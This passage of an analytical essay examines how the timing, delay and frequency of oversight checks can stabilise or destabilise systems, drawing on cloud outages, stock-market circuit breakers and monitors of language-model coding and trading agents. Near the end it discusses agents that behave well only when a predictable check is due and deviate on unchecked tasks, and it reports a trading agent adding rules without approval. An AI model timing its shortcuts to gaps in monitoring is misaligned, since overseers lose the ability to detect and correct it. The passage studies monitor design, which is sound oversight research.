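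It is less clear that this was the kind of oscillation Itkin's equations describe. Machines went in and out of service because the missing settings made the checks unreliable, and AWS does not report that each removal caused the next failed check. AWS turned the failover back on that afternoon and plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover, which amounts to capping the correction strength.

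### Overloads that outlast their cause

Another part of the outage continued after its original cause was gone. Physical servers need a temporary registration, or lease, before they can host new virtual machines, and many leases expired while the database was down. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The system made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

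Computer scientists call this pattern a metastable failure. A temporary shock pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's own response keeps it there. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced a general framework for these failures. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 likely cases. It attributed at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over the previous decade to metastable failures. In more than half of the cases it studied, the failure was sustained by retries, which are requests that programs resend after getting no answer.

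*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how retries can keep a server overloaded after a surge in demand ends. The server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, and clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. A backlog of 20 overdue requests adds five retries per step, which uses up the spare capacity. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one it processes so many duplicates that the backlog keeps growing even after demand returns to 30.

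Retrying is a protective response but not oversight, because the client does not judge or correct the server's work. The count by Huang and colleagues therefore shows that protective responses often sustain overloads, but it does not measure how often overseers do.

### A cluster manager that put working servers to sleep

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe a case that does involve an overseer, based on an internal report from an unnamed gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal (a heartbeat). When a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one.

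After several servers crashed, the others had to carry their load and became too busy to send heartbeats on time. The manager treated these servers as crashed too, putting them to sleep and waking replacements. Servers went to sleep almost at once but took much longer to wake, so for a while even fewer shared the load and more missed their heartbeats. By the time the replacements woke, the old servers were asleep, and the replacements became overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed machines had recovered.

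This is the clearest case of an overseer destabilising a system in the strict sense, because the manager's corrections kept the trouble going after the crashes had started it. The cause was not apparent from the code of the manager or the servers, since each part responded sensibly to the data it received.

The proposed fix is for the manager to delay the sleep command for longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the interval between heartbeat checks. It still wakes a replacement immediately. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that the number of active servers then returns to the minimum and stays there, provided that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The fix works even if the designer does not know that overload delays heartbeats.

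They mention another loop of this kind, which began when an air-conditioning failure caused a server to overheat. A thermal manager put the server to sleep to cool it. A load balancer then treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, so it overheated again. Each program protected the system against one problem, and few designers would think to model load and temperature together. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can use queueing models and simulators to find the conditions in which a service is vulnerable, but such models can only include interactions that someone has thought of.

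### China's stock-market circuit breaker

An intervention in a market can do harm before it happens because traders, unlike servers monitored by health checks, can anticipate it and sell their shares first.

A circuit breaker stops trading after a large price movement, to prevent panic. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, after its main share index, the CSI 300, had lost 45% in three months of 2015. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, shares were already falling. The Taipei Times (2016) attributed the fall to weak manufacturing figures and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

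The following times come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. The restart times are calculated from the length of the halt.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading restarts | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

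On 7 January the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. Between the end of December and the close that day, share prices fell 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, who denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good.

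The usual explanation is the magnet effect. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares during the afternoon, and the index is down 4.5%. A halt could leave the investor unable to sell, so selling now is safer. If enough investors reason this way, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. After the first halt in China, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market until the next day, which made waiting even riskier.

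*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, shares become less attractive to hold as prices near the threshold for a halt, because owners would be unable to respond to news during the halt. Prices then fall further and become more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. US futures data from 2013 to 2020 fit these predictions. However, they are weak evidence that the breaker is responsible, because a market that has just fallen sharply is likely to be volatile with or without one.

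Jian and colleagues had a better comparison, because the index had also moved far enough to trigger a halt when there was no breaker. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the threshold only when the breaker was in force, but they found no increase in ordinary volatility or in the probability that the next price movement would be downward. China's rule lasted only four trading days, and studies of other markets disagree about whether the magnet effect exists.

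Some evidence suggests that oversight mechanisms can strengthen each other's destabilising effects. Exchanges can halt the whole market, and they also limit how far a single share's price can move in a day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that these daily limits attracted prices more strongly when a market-wide halt was near, though this result comes from a small group of shares.

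The Chinese breaker probably amplified a fall that it did not start. It measured the index correctly and acted promptly, so neither error nor delay explains the harm. Traders were responding to a halt they expected, unlike the agents in Itkin's model of punishment, who respond to an out-of-date alarm.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a different kind of halt came just before a recovery. A large investor was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the US regulators' report on what followed. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as volume rose. By 2:45 p.m. prices had fallen rapidly, and the remaining buy orders were less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

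At that point, the exchange's software detected that pending sales could push the price down too far, and paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new opening price. Prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. It has an interest in saying so, and we cannot know what would have happened without the pause. But the selling program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when prices began to recover, so its completion did not start the recovery. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, although there were still far fewer orders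 than before. The pause seems to have interrupted the fall without fully restoring the market.

The two mechanisms differed in several ways that matter.

| | Chinese circuit breaker | E-mini pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Index moves 5% or 7% from the previous close | Pending orders would move the price too far at once |
| Length | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | 5 seconds |
| Cost to a trader of getting caught | Possibly unable to sell until the next day | Very small |

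Few traders would rush to sell to avoid a five-second wait. The trigger for the pause was also harder to anticipate than a published percentage, and it detected a shortage of buyers more directly. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen similarly recommends that regulators look for signs that a market has stopped working, not just for falling prices. Chen found no obvious signs of this before the four US halts in March 2020. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts that a trigger based on volatility would also weaken the magnet effect.

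The E-mini also had the advantage of trading on only one exchange. US shares trade on many, and no pause covered them all. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this made matters worse. If so, slowing trading on only some exchanges may have destabilised the market for those shares, even though a pause covering all E-mini trading had steadied the E-mini.

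### Incidents involving AI agents

Documented failures of deployed AI agents mostly involve too little oversight. Arthur's *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug* reviews public incidents over 16 months and attributes them to excessive permissions, unlimited retries and credentials that nobody had replaced. It does not list monitoring as a cause, but it is one developer's interpretation.

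Amazon's retail website suffered several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked purchases for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents mentioned a series of incidents linked to changes made with AI assistance. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that AI-written code was not its root cause. Either way, this is a case of oversight failing to stop harmful changes rather than causing them.

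The idea that agents will destabilise one another with corrections is still a prediction. SiliconANGLE's *Well behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which one agent moves jobs from an overloaded queue to a second queue and another agent moves them back. This could happen, and simpler programs did something similar on the gaming platform, but the article does not report a real case.

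### The AllPath trading agent

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of checks on a deployed agent. It describes a personal trading agent of the same name that buys and sells at live market prices with simulated money. Each night the agent reviews its own trading and proposes changes to its strategies. Zhang, who also operates the system, at first approved or rejected each change by hand, then let changes take effect automatically if they passed checks written in code.

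| | Human approval (11–27 August) | Automatic (27 August–2 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Changes that took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Time from proposal to decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes |

The code checks rejected nothing in either period. The operator rejected two proposals that had passed them, both to buy after prices had risen, because the operator believed semiconductor shares would fall again. In the second period, the agent added 19 rules without approval, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Removing the approval gate therefore postponed human review more than it eliminated it. The removals do not prove that the 11 rules were bad, since an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons.

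Neither arrangement produced obvious instability. If the agent and the operator had been repeatedly undoing each other's edits, we would expect some of the conditions the agent modified to have returned to their earlier values, and none did. It would also help to know whether the agent proposed any of the 11 deleted rules again.

The overseers failed to stop the worst problems. For several days, all four live strategies were marked as drafts, so they were unmonitored and their automatic loss limits were inactive. Every page displayed them as normal, and the operator found the fault by hand.

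In one incident, however, a safeguard added to the damage. Some rules could fire only once, to prevent repeated orders. When the broker's system returned a success message with no order number, AllPath recorded five trades that had never happened and marked the five rules as used, so they could not fire again until somebody reset them. The safeguard did not cause the false records or create a feedback loop.

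AllPath also shows how to avoid the kind of stale check that failed to prevent the AWS outage. It applies a change only if, at that moment, the strategy file is still identical to the version on which the agent based its proposal. Before deployment, reviewers had found that approving an old proposal could silently undo a newer change that tightened a limit on losses, so even a careful human approval could have made the system less safe.

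Zhang does not claim that either arrangement was safer. The only operator, who judged the proposals, also wrote the study, and market conditions changed between the two periods. No real money was at risk. The system's emergency brake, which would have restored human approval after large losses, never activated, so the study cannot show whether it would have helped.

### Rare events or missing records?

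The lack of AI cases could mean that oversight seldom destabilises agents. Many agents work alone or stop while they wait for approval, so a delayed correction cannot overshoot. Their overseers may also intervene less often than an automated health checker, which can remove and restore machines all night. AllPath's operator made six decisions about nightly changes in two and a half weeks.

Poor reporting could equally explain the lack of cases. Huang and colleagues could study metastable failures because cloud companies publish detailed accounts of their outages. AWS promises a public summary of the extent, contributing factors and company response after any outage with broad and significant effects. It keeps each summary available for at least five years. There is no comparable public collection for AI agents, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how multi-agent systems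 fail.

Even public reports may not reveal a pattern until someone looks for it. The earliest AWS case that Huang and colleagues identified dates from 2011, ten years before the general framework appeared. Engineers had been using various names for such failures. If an AI agent abandons a task after a series of confusing corrections, its operator may record only that the agent failed. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

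To settle the question, organisations would need to record the following for each intervention:

- what the overseer observed, and when
- what it concluded, and whether that was correct
- what correction it made, and when the correction took effect
- what the agents had done in the meantime, and what they did next.

These records would need to cover ordinary days as well as failures, because an overseer that intervenes often will appear in many incident reports whether or not it contributes to the incidents. Reports should also include what happened when someone turned the overseer off while the original fault was still present, since this was the most informative step in the AWS outage.

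Organisations can make that comparison before an emergency. Suppose the insurer's agents keep raising and lowering the same proposed payments. The insurer could have the verifier check every claim but withhold its corrections from a random selection. A person would approve each payment before it was sent. If the amounts settle on the selected claims and keep swinging on the rest, the verifier's corrections are causing the oscillation.

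## How the timing and frequency of checks change the result

Checking more often gives an overseer more readings, but it does not shorten the delay in each reading. An overseer who checks frequently can therefore catch an error early and still correct it twice, because the next reading may not yet reflect the first correction.

### Correcting at every step or every third step

Suppose an error has stood at 1 for some time, the delay is two steps, and the correction strength is 0.9. Each time the overseer makes a correction, it subtracts 0.9 times the error from two steps earlier. At other steps, the error doesn't change.

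| Overseer corrects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −1.79 | −1.07 | 0.46 | 2.07 | 3.03 | 2.62 |
| Every second step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.63 |
| Every third step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Correcting at every step makes the error grow, because the correction strength of 0.9 exceeds the critical value of 0.618 that Itkin's formula gives for this delay. By step 3 the overseer has made three corrections, all based on a reading of 1, and subtracted 2.7 in total. Correcting every third step cuts the error to a tenth each time, because each new reading already reflects the previous correction.

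Correcting every second step keeps the system barely stable. Each correction still overlaps with the one before, and a disturbance takes about 26 steps to halve.

Waiting between corrections also makes a wider range of correction strengths safe. With a correction every third step, the error shrinks at any strength between 0 and 2. An overseer could instead correct more gently at every step, but even at the best strength for that, about 0.15, roughly 30% of the error remains after every three steps.

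Act-and-wait control switches feedback on for one step, then off for the rest of a period longer than the feedback delay (Insperger and Stépán, 2007, *Act-and-wait control concept for discrete-time systems with feedback delay*). Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) applied it to simulated remote driving along a straight line. With steering settings chosen for a half-second delay, the system became unstable when the delay rose to one second. Adding the waits restored stability without changing the settings.

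The wait between corrections has to cover the longest delay, not the average one. A language-model verifier may answer in seconds or spend several minutes searching, so a fixed wait will sometimes be too short. It would be safer for the verifier to send each correction only after the agent has replied to the last one.

### What waiting costs

Agents can make new errors while the overseer waits. Suppose they add 0.1 to the error at every step and everything else stays the same.

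| Steps between corrections | Error just after a correction | Error just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 1.53 |
| 24 | 0.57 | 2.87 |

Once the last correction is visible, waiting longer only lets the error grow. Correcting every second step would keep the error lower still, between 0.12 and 0.22, but the team would recover very slowly from a sudden shock. The best interval depends on whether steady drift or occasional shocks are the bigger problem.

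Du and Chan (2026) reach a similar conclusion about drift in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models that supervise physical systems such as vehicles and power grids. In these designs, the model sets targets and limits for a fast conventional controller, which uses them until the model's next call. If the controller can absorb small disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the whole system's deviation is bounded too. The bound grows with the size of the model's errors and the interval between calls.

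Du and Chan describe this as "a design template, not a theorem", and it does not support checking ever more often. They always space calls to the model at least as far apart as the time it takes to answer. The template also relies on a fast controller that is stable by itself, which a team of language-model agents usually lacks.

### A minimum time between switches

Some overseers switch a system between modes instead of adjusting a number. Switching too often can destabilise a system even if every mode is stable on its own and the overseer's information is up to date.

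Suppose the insurer described earlier can run its agents in a strict mode or a fast mode. In both modes, half of the open complaints and half of the doubtful payments clear each day. In strict mode, every doubtful payment open that morning also prompts a new complaint about the delay. In fast mode, every complaint open that morning also leads to a new doubtful payment, made in haste. The table starts with 100 doubtful payments and no complaints, and shows the total of the two backlogs.

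| Insurer switches mode | Backlog after 6 days | Backlog after 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Never (always strict) | 20 | 0.6 |
| Every three days | 67 | 40 |
| Every two days | 139 | 165 |
| Every day | 373 | 1,155 |

The insurer would clear everything if it stayed in either mode. But strict mode turns doubtful payments into complaints, and fast mode turns complaints back into doubtful payments. If the insurer switches daily, it does so just as the new backlog peaks.

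The standard remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period that the system must spend in each mode. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), note that switching among stable systems can make the state grow without limit, but a long enough dwell time prevents this. They then prove that the dwell time only has to hold on average. The system can make a few quick switches if the number of switches in any period does not exceed a fixed allowance plus the length of the period divided by the average dwell time.

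An average interval has to be longer than a strict minimum to give the same protection. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) constructs a system that is stable when every interval between switches meets a minimum, but not when the intervals only average that length and some are shorter. If the insurer allows exceptions for urgent cases, it should lengthen the usual interval.

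A minimum period can also keep the overseer in the wrong mode. Hespanha and Morse warn that in some nonlinear systems the state can grow without bound before the next permitted switch. The insurer could reduce this danger by tightening its gate immediately and applying the minimum period only before relaxing it.

### Separate thresholds for stepping in and stepping back

An overseer with a single threshold may switch back and forth because of noise. If the insurer tightens its gate when the measured error rate exceeds 6% and relaxes it when the rate falls below 6%, successive readings of 5.9%, 6.2%, 5.8% and 6.1% will change the gate each time the rate crosses the threshold. If it tightens the gate at 8% and relaxes it at 4%, none of these readings has any effect. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis.

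Hespanha and Morse analyse a related rule for a supervisor that chooses among several controllers. The supervisor switches only when another controller's error score is lower than the current one's by a set margin. They prove that this rule can keep switching slow on average even when measurements are noisy, and a larger margin makes it slower.

Separate thresholds for tightening and relaxing the gate do not eliminate the swings caused by delay, and can widen them. Suppose the error rate rises by 2 points a day under the relaxed gate and falls by 2 points a day under the strict one, and the gate responds a day late. With a single threshold at 6%, the rate swings between 4% and 8%. With thresholds at 4% and 8%, the insurer switches half as often, but the rate swings between 2% and 10%.

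### Checks triggered by events

Checks at fixed times waste effort when nothing has changed and come too late when something changes quickly. An event-triggered overseer instead checks when a measurement crosses a limit or an agent does something unusual. In the drift example, it could check whenever the error reached 0.5.

However, the trigger must be able to detect the problem. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor called LivePlan that intervenes when a coding agent's actions match a known pattern, such as repeating in a loop. The agent failed on 152 of 300 software bugs, and in 35 of those failures LivePlan detected no known pattern. The agent had edited the wrong part of the program, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the bug, and these reasoning errors left no unusual pattern in its actions.

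A maximum interval between checks protects against a trigger that never fires. An overseer also needs a minimum interval between corrections, because one serious error may set off several triggers before the first correction takes effect.

### An adaptive schedule for coding agents

Wang and colleagues' own system, Cadence, adjusts the interval between checks according to how the agent is doing. The interval starts at five steps. At each check, a language model reads the agent's recent work and the action it is about to take. If the work is broadly on track, the monitor lets the action go ahead, adds advice and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the action, has the agent choose a different one and resets the interval to five.

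On the same 300 bugs, one agent solved 17.0% alone and 42.3% with Cadence. To find out how much the schedule contributed, Wang and colleagues kept the two kinds of intervention but ran the checks at regular intervals.

| Schedule | Checks per task | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 12.45 | 45.7% |
| Every 5 steps | 8.03 | 42.0% |
| Every 7 steps | 5.07 | 33.3% |
| Adaptive, from 5 to 20 steps | 5.90 | 42.3% |

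The adaptive schedule led to about as many solved bugs as a check every five steps, with about a quarter fewer checks. It did not lead to more solved bugs than the most frequent schedule, though the difference between the two could be chance (p = 0.24). Its main benefit is therefore that it needs fewer checks, and even that depends on the settings. The success rate fell to 34.0% when the interval grew by six steps at a time instead of two.

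These results favour frequent checks, but delay could do no harm in these tests because the agent always paused while the monitor worked. An earlier monitor, Wink, lets the agent continue in the meantime, so its advice arrives an unpredictable number of steps later. Wang and colleagues removed this feature from their comparison because the variable delay would have confounded the results.

Another experiment tested whether frequent checks disrupt good work. It used a stronger agent and a simple monitor that only gave advice, and separated the 145 bugs the agent had solved alone from the 155 it had not. Among the unsolved bugs, the monitor raised success to 23.9% when it checked every three steps and to 14.2% when it checked every 15. Among the solved ones, success stayed above 88% at every interval. Under monitoring, the agent therefore failed on up to 12% of the bugs it had previously solved,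 although it would probably have failed on some of them in a second attempt anyway.

Cadence helped weaker agents most. It added 25 points for the agent that solved 17% alone, 15 points for one that solved 38%, and 5 points for one that solved 48%. We would expect this, since a better agent has fewer failing runs to rescue. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smallest gain also arose because the best agent finished in fewer steps, which gave the monitor fewer chances to intervene.

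The quality of the checks mattered about as much as their timing. The first agent's success rate fell from 42.3% to 37.3% when a second model served as the monitor, and to 33.3% with a third. Wang and colleagues examined 284 failures under Cadence and attributed only 23 to timing, all in tasks that ended before the first check. In 141 cases the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor guidance, and in 112 the agent accepted good guidance but did not carry it out fully.

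### How long an agent can run unsupervised

An organisation may also want to know the longest it can safely leave a system alone. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives this period by dividing the spare quality by the rate at which quality declines:

T = (C − p − λH)/μ

- C is the best quality the system can deliver with its present agents and checks.
- p is the lowest acceptable quality.
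- λH is an allowance for complexity. H measures how unpredictable the workflow is, and λ is the quality lost per unit of H.
- μ is the drift, or how much quality falls in each unit of time.

Azevedo's worked example is a partly reconstructed software team with C = 0.86, p = 0.75, λH = 0.046 and drift μ = 0.012. The spare quality (C − p − λH) is 0.064, so the system can run for about 5.3 units of time (0.064 / 0.012) before a person has to intervene. Doubling the drift would halve that period.

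The period of 5.3 units is an average, so it is not a safe limit. Quality fluctuates at random in the model, and occasionally it takes very long to fall to the minimum, which raises the average. An organisation that always waited the full 5.3 units would therefore find quality already below the minimum more than half the time. In Azevedo's simulations, the formula also overestimated the period by about 20%. None of these simulations included a language model.

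The organisation also has to measure drift in the agent's work before it is corrected. In the worked case, the reviewed agent is right 62% of the time, and corrections raise the quality of what it delivers to 90%. If the agent's own success rate fell by 10 points, the delivered quality would fall by less than 3, so someone who watched only the finished work would notice the decline late. Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction.

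Azevedo's formula sets an upper limit on the interval between corrections, and the delay before a correction takes effect sets a lower one. If a correction takes effect after two hours and quality becomes unacceptable after ten, the overseer can choose any interval between two and ten hours. If the correction takes twelve hours, no interval works, and the organisation has to speed up the checks, reduce the drift or pause the agents while they wait.

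### Spacing a fixed number of reviews

Luo and Ding (2026) argue in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that a person who can review a long task only a few times should start early and leave longer gaps later, rather than space the reviews evenly.

Luo and Ding model an agent that builds something in stages without knowing exactly what the person wants. Its expected error grows with every stage since the last review. Each review reduces the errors made so far, but later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule the gaps between reviews never get shorter. The only reason is that later reviews take more effort. If every review took the same effort, the best gaps would differ by at most one stage.

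The scheduling algorithm starts by placing the reviews as early as possible, then adds the remaining stages one at a time to whichever gap an extra stage adds the smallest penalty in. In an example with ten stages and three reviews that each halve the errors, the only other input is the effort of reading one more stage relative to the error the agent adds in one stage.

| Relative cost of reading | Best stages for the three reviews |
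|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2, 5 and 8 |
| 0.7 | 1, 4 and 8 |
| 2.1 | 1, 2 and 6 |

Luo and Ding tested several schedules on two tasks, with language models playing both the agent and the human reviewer. Another model scored the results out of ten.

| Reviews after stages | Quality of 40 literature reviews | Quality of 10 web pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
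| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Having any reviews made far more difference than how they were spaced. The best uneven schedule beat the nearly even one (stages 2, 5 and 8) by 0.05 points on the literature reviews and 0.18 on the web pages, both within the margin of error. Its main advantage was that it required less reading. For the web pages, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 covered a third less material than the nearly even schedule did.

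A model acting as the reviewer does not get tired, so the experiments do not show whether lighter reading would reduce approval fatigue. The principle also assumes that the agent can still revise its earlier work at each review. It would be a poor guide for the insurer's pipeline, where the most dangerous step, the payment, comes last.

### Checks before irreversible actions

Checks made at intervals, however short, cannot reliably prevent a single action from doing permanent harm. With Cadence, the monitor inspected about one step in eight before the agent carried it out. If an unchecked step had deleted a customer database, the next check would have come too late. Each irreversible action therefore needs its own check, triggered by the type of action rather than by a schedule.

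*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. Real-time oversight can stop or override a single output before it causes harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks, and can prevent future harm by changing or retraining the system. An organisation needs both, because a slow review cannot recall a payment that has already been made, and a gate that checks one payment at a time may miss a gradual drift.

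Whether to check before or after an action depends on how much the organisation could recover later. Suppose one in 1,000 of an insurer's large transfers goes to a fraudster and loses £20,000 for good, and a check catches 80% of these. Checking in advance then saves an average of £16 per transfer. Suppose also that one small refund in 100 is £200 too high, a check again catches 80% of the mistakes, and the insurer can recover 90% of the overpayments it finds afterwards. Checking refunds in advance then saves only 16p more per refund than checking them later. If each check costs £2, the insurer should check every large transfer in advance and check only enough refunds afterwards to notice a systematic fault.

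An approval gate takes up the reviewer's time and attention, delays every action, good or bad, and sometimes refuses a good one. In a team, other agents may also change the facts while a request waits, so approved actions need the same check that AllPath makes just before it applies a change.

Gates have an advantage for stability because refusing an action before the agent takes it leaves nothing to reverse. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that blocking an action works better than commenting on it. The agent solved 35.0% of bugs when the monitor could only advise, 38.0% when every intervention replaced the agent's action, and 42.3% when the monitor could choose between the two. In one case, the agent was about to submit a repair to code that would never run in the situation at issue. The monitor blocked the submission and identified the right place, and the agent then fixed the bug.

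### Predictable and random checks

An agent that knows when the next check will come can behave well for the check and take shortcuts the rest of the time. Random checks remove this opportunity, but they deter an agent only if they are frequent enough.

In Itkin's worked case of delayed punishment, an agent gains 2 by deviating and loses 7 if the overseer punishes it. With these values, if the overseer checks 30% of tasks and the agent knows which ones, it deviates on the other 70%. If the checks are random, its average loss from punishment is 2.1 per deviation, which is more than it gains, so it has no reason to deviate. If the overseer randomly checks only 20% of tasks, the average loss is 1.4, so the agent deviates on every task and the overseer catches a fifth of the deviations. An agent that knew the schedule would deviate on the unchecked 80%, so the same number of deviations would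 go uncaught either way.

Random checks at a constant rate could also prevent the cycles in Itkin's model. Agents then have no quiet period to exploit, and the share that deviates falls steadily towards zero if the average penalty exceeds the gain, or rises steadily towards 100% if the gain is larger. An overseer that raises the checking rate whenever it finds more deviation restores the feedback and the risk of cycles.

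Random timing conflicts with act-and-wait, because two checks may fall so close together that the overseer corrects the same error twice. A guaranteed gap after each check would prevent this, but agents would then know when nobody was looking. The overseer would do better to check at random times and hold back any correction until the previous one has taken effect. It can still record deviations it finds during the wait.

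There is little evidence on whether the timing and frequency of checks matter for language-model agents. Azevedo models an overseer that reviews each task with a fixed probability, but the agents in that model do not adapt to it. A language model could in principle detect a regular schedule within one long task, since a monitor like Cadence leaves a message in the agent's record at every check. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents behave differently just after such a message.

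### Which measures answer which argument

Most of these measures address only one or two of the arguments that oversight does harm.

| Measure | Argument it answers | Tested with language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting until the last correction is visible | Late, forceful correction causes oscillation | No |
| Minimum time between switches, separate thresholds | Oscillation, when the overseer changes modes | No |
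| Random checks at a constant rate | Agents exploit the overseer's quiet periods | No |
| Longer intervals while work goes well | Interventions disrupt good work; reviewers tire | Yes, for success rates but not for fatigue |
| A few reviews, placed early | Reviewers tire | Yes, with a model as the reviewer |

The table leaves out checks before irreversible actions because they are a response to the opposite argument, that too little oversight is the greater danger. Anthropic's automated reviewer is the best evidence that such checks can work for language-model agents.

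The measures researchers have tried on language-model agents mostly save effort. Measures against instability come from control theory and have not been tested on these agents.

### A comparison of intervals at different delays

To find the best cadence, researchers would have to vary the interval between checks separately from the delay in delivering advice. They could run coding agents with a monitor that checks every 1, 3, 6 or 12 steps, and deliver its advice either immediately or two or five steps later, while the agent continues to work. They would also need runs without a monitor, and runs in which the monitor records its advice but does not send it.

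If stale corrections are the problem, the best interval between checks should lengthen as corrections take longer to arrive. Checking at every step might work best when corrections arrive immediately, but with a delay of five steps it should do worse than checking every six. If frequent checks did equal harm at every delay, the interruptions themselves would be to blame. If they did no harm at any delay, defenders of oversight would be right about this kind of work, and cost would be the main reason to check less often.

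The researchers should measure more than the success rate. They could plant an error partway through each task, record how many steps the agent takes to recover, and count how often it undoes one of its own changes and then redoes it. These measures could reveal oscillation even if most runs eventually succeeded.

The experiment would have to be large. In Wang and colleagues' study, the most frequent schedule beat the adaptive one by about 3 points on 300 bugs. An experiment would need about 1,400 bugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, if its two schedules gave different outcomes as often as those did. An organisation that cannot run that many could extend the pilot test described earlier by trying two or three intervals on its own tasks, which should at least reveal a schedule that does serious harm.
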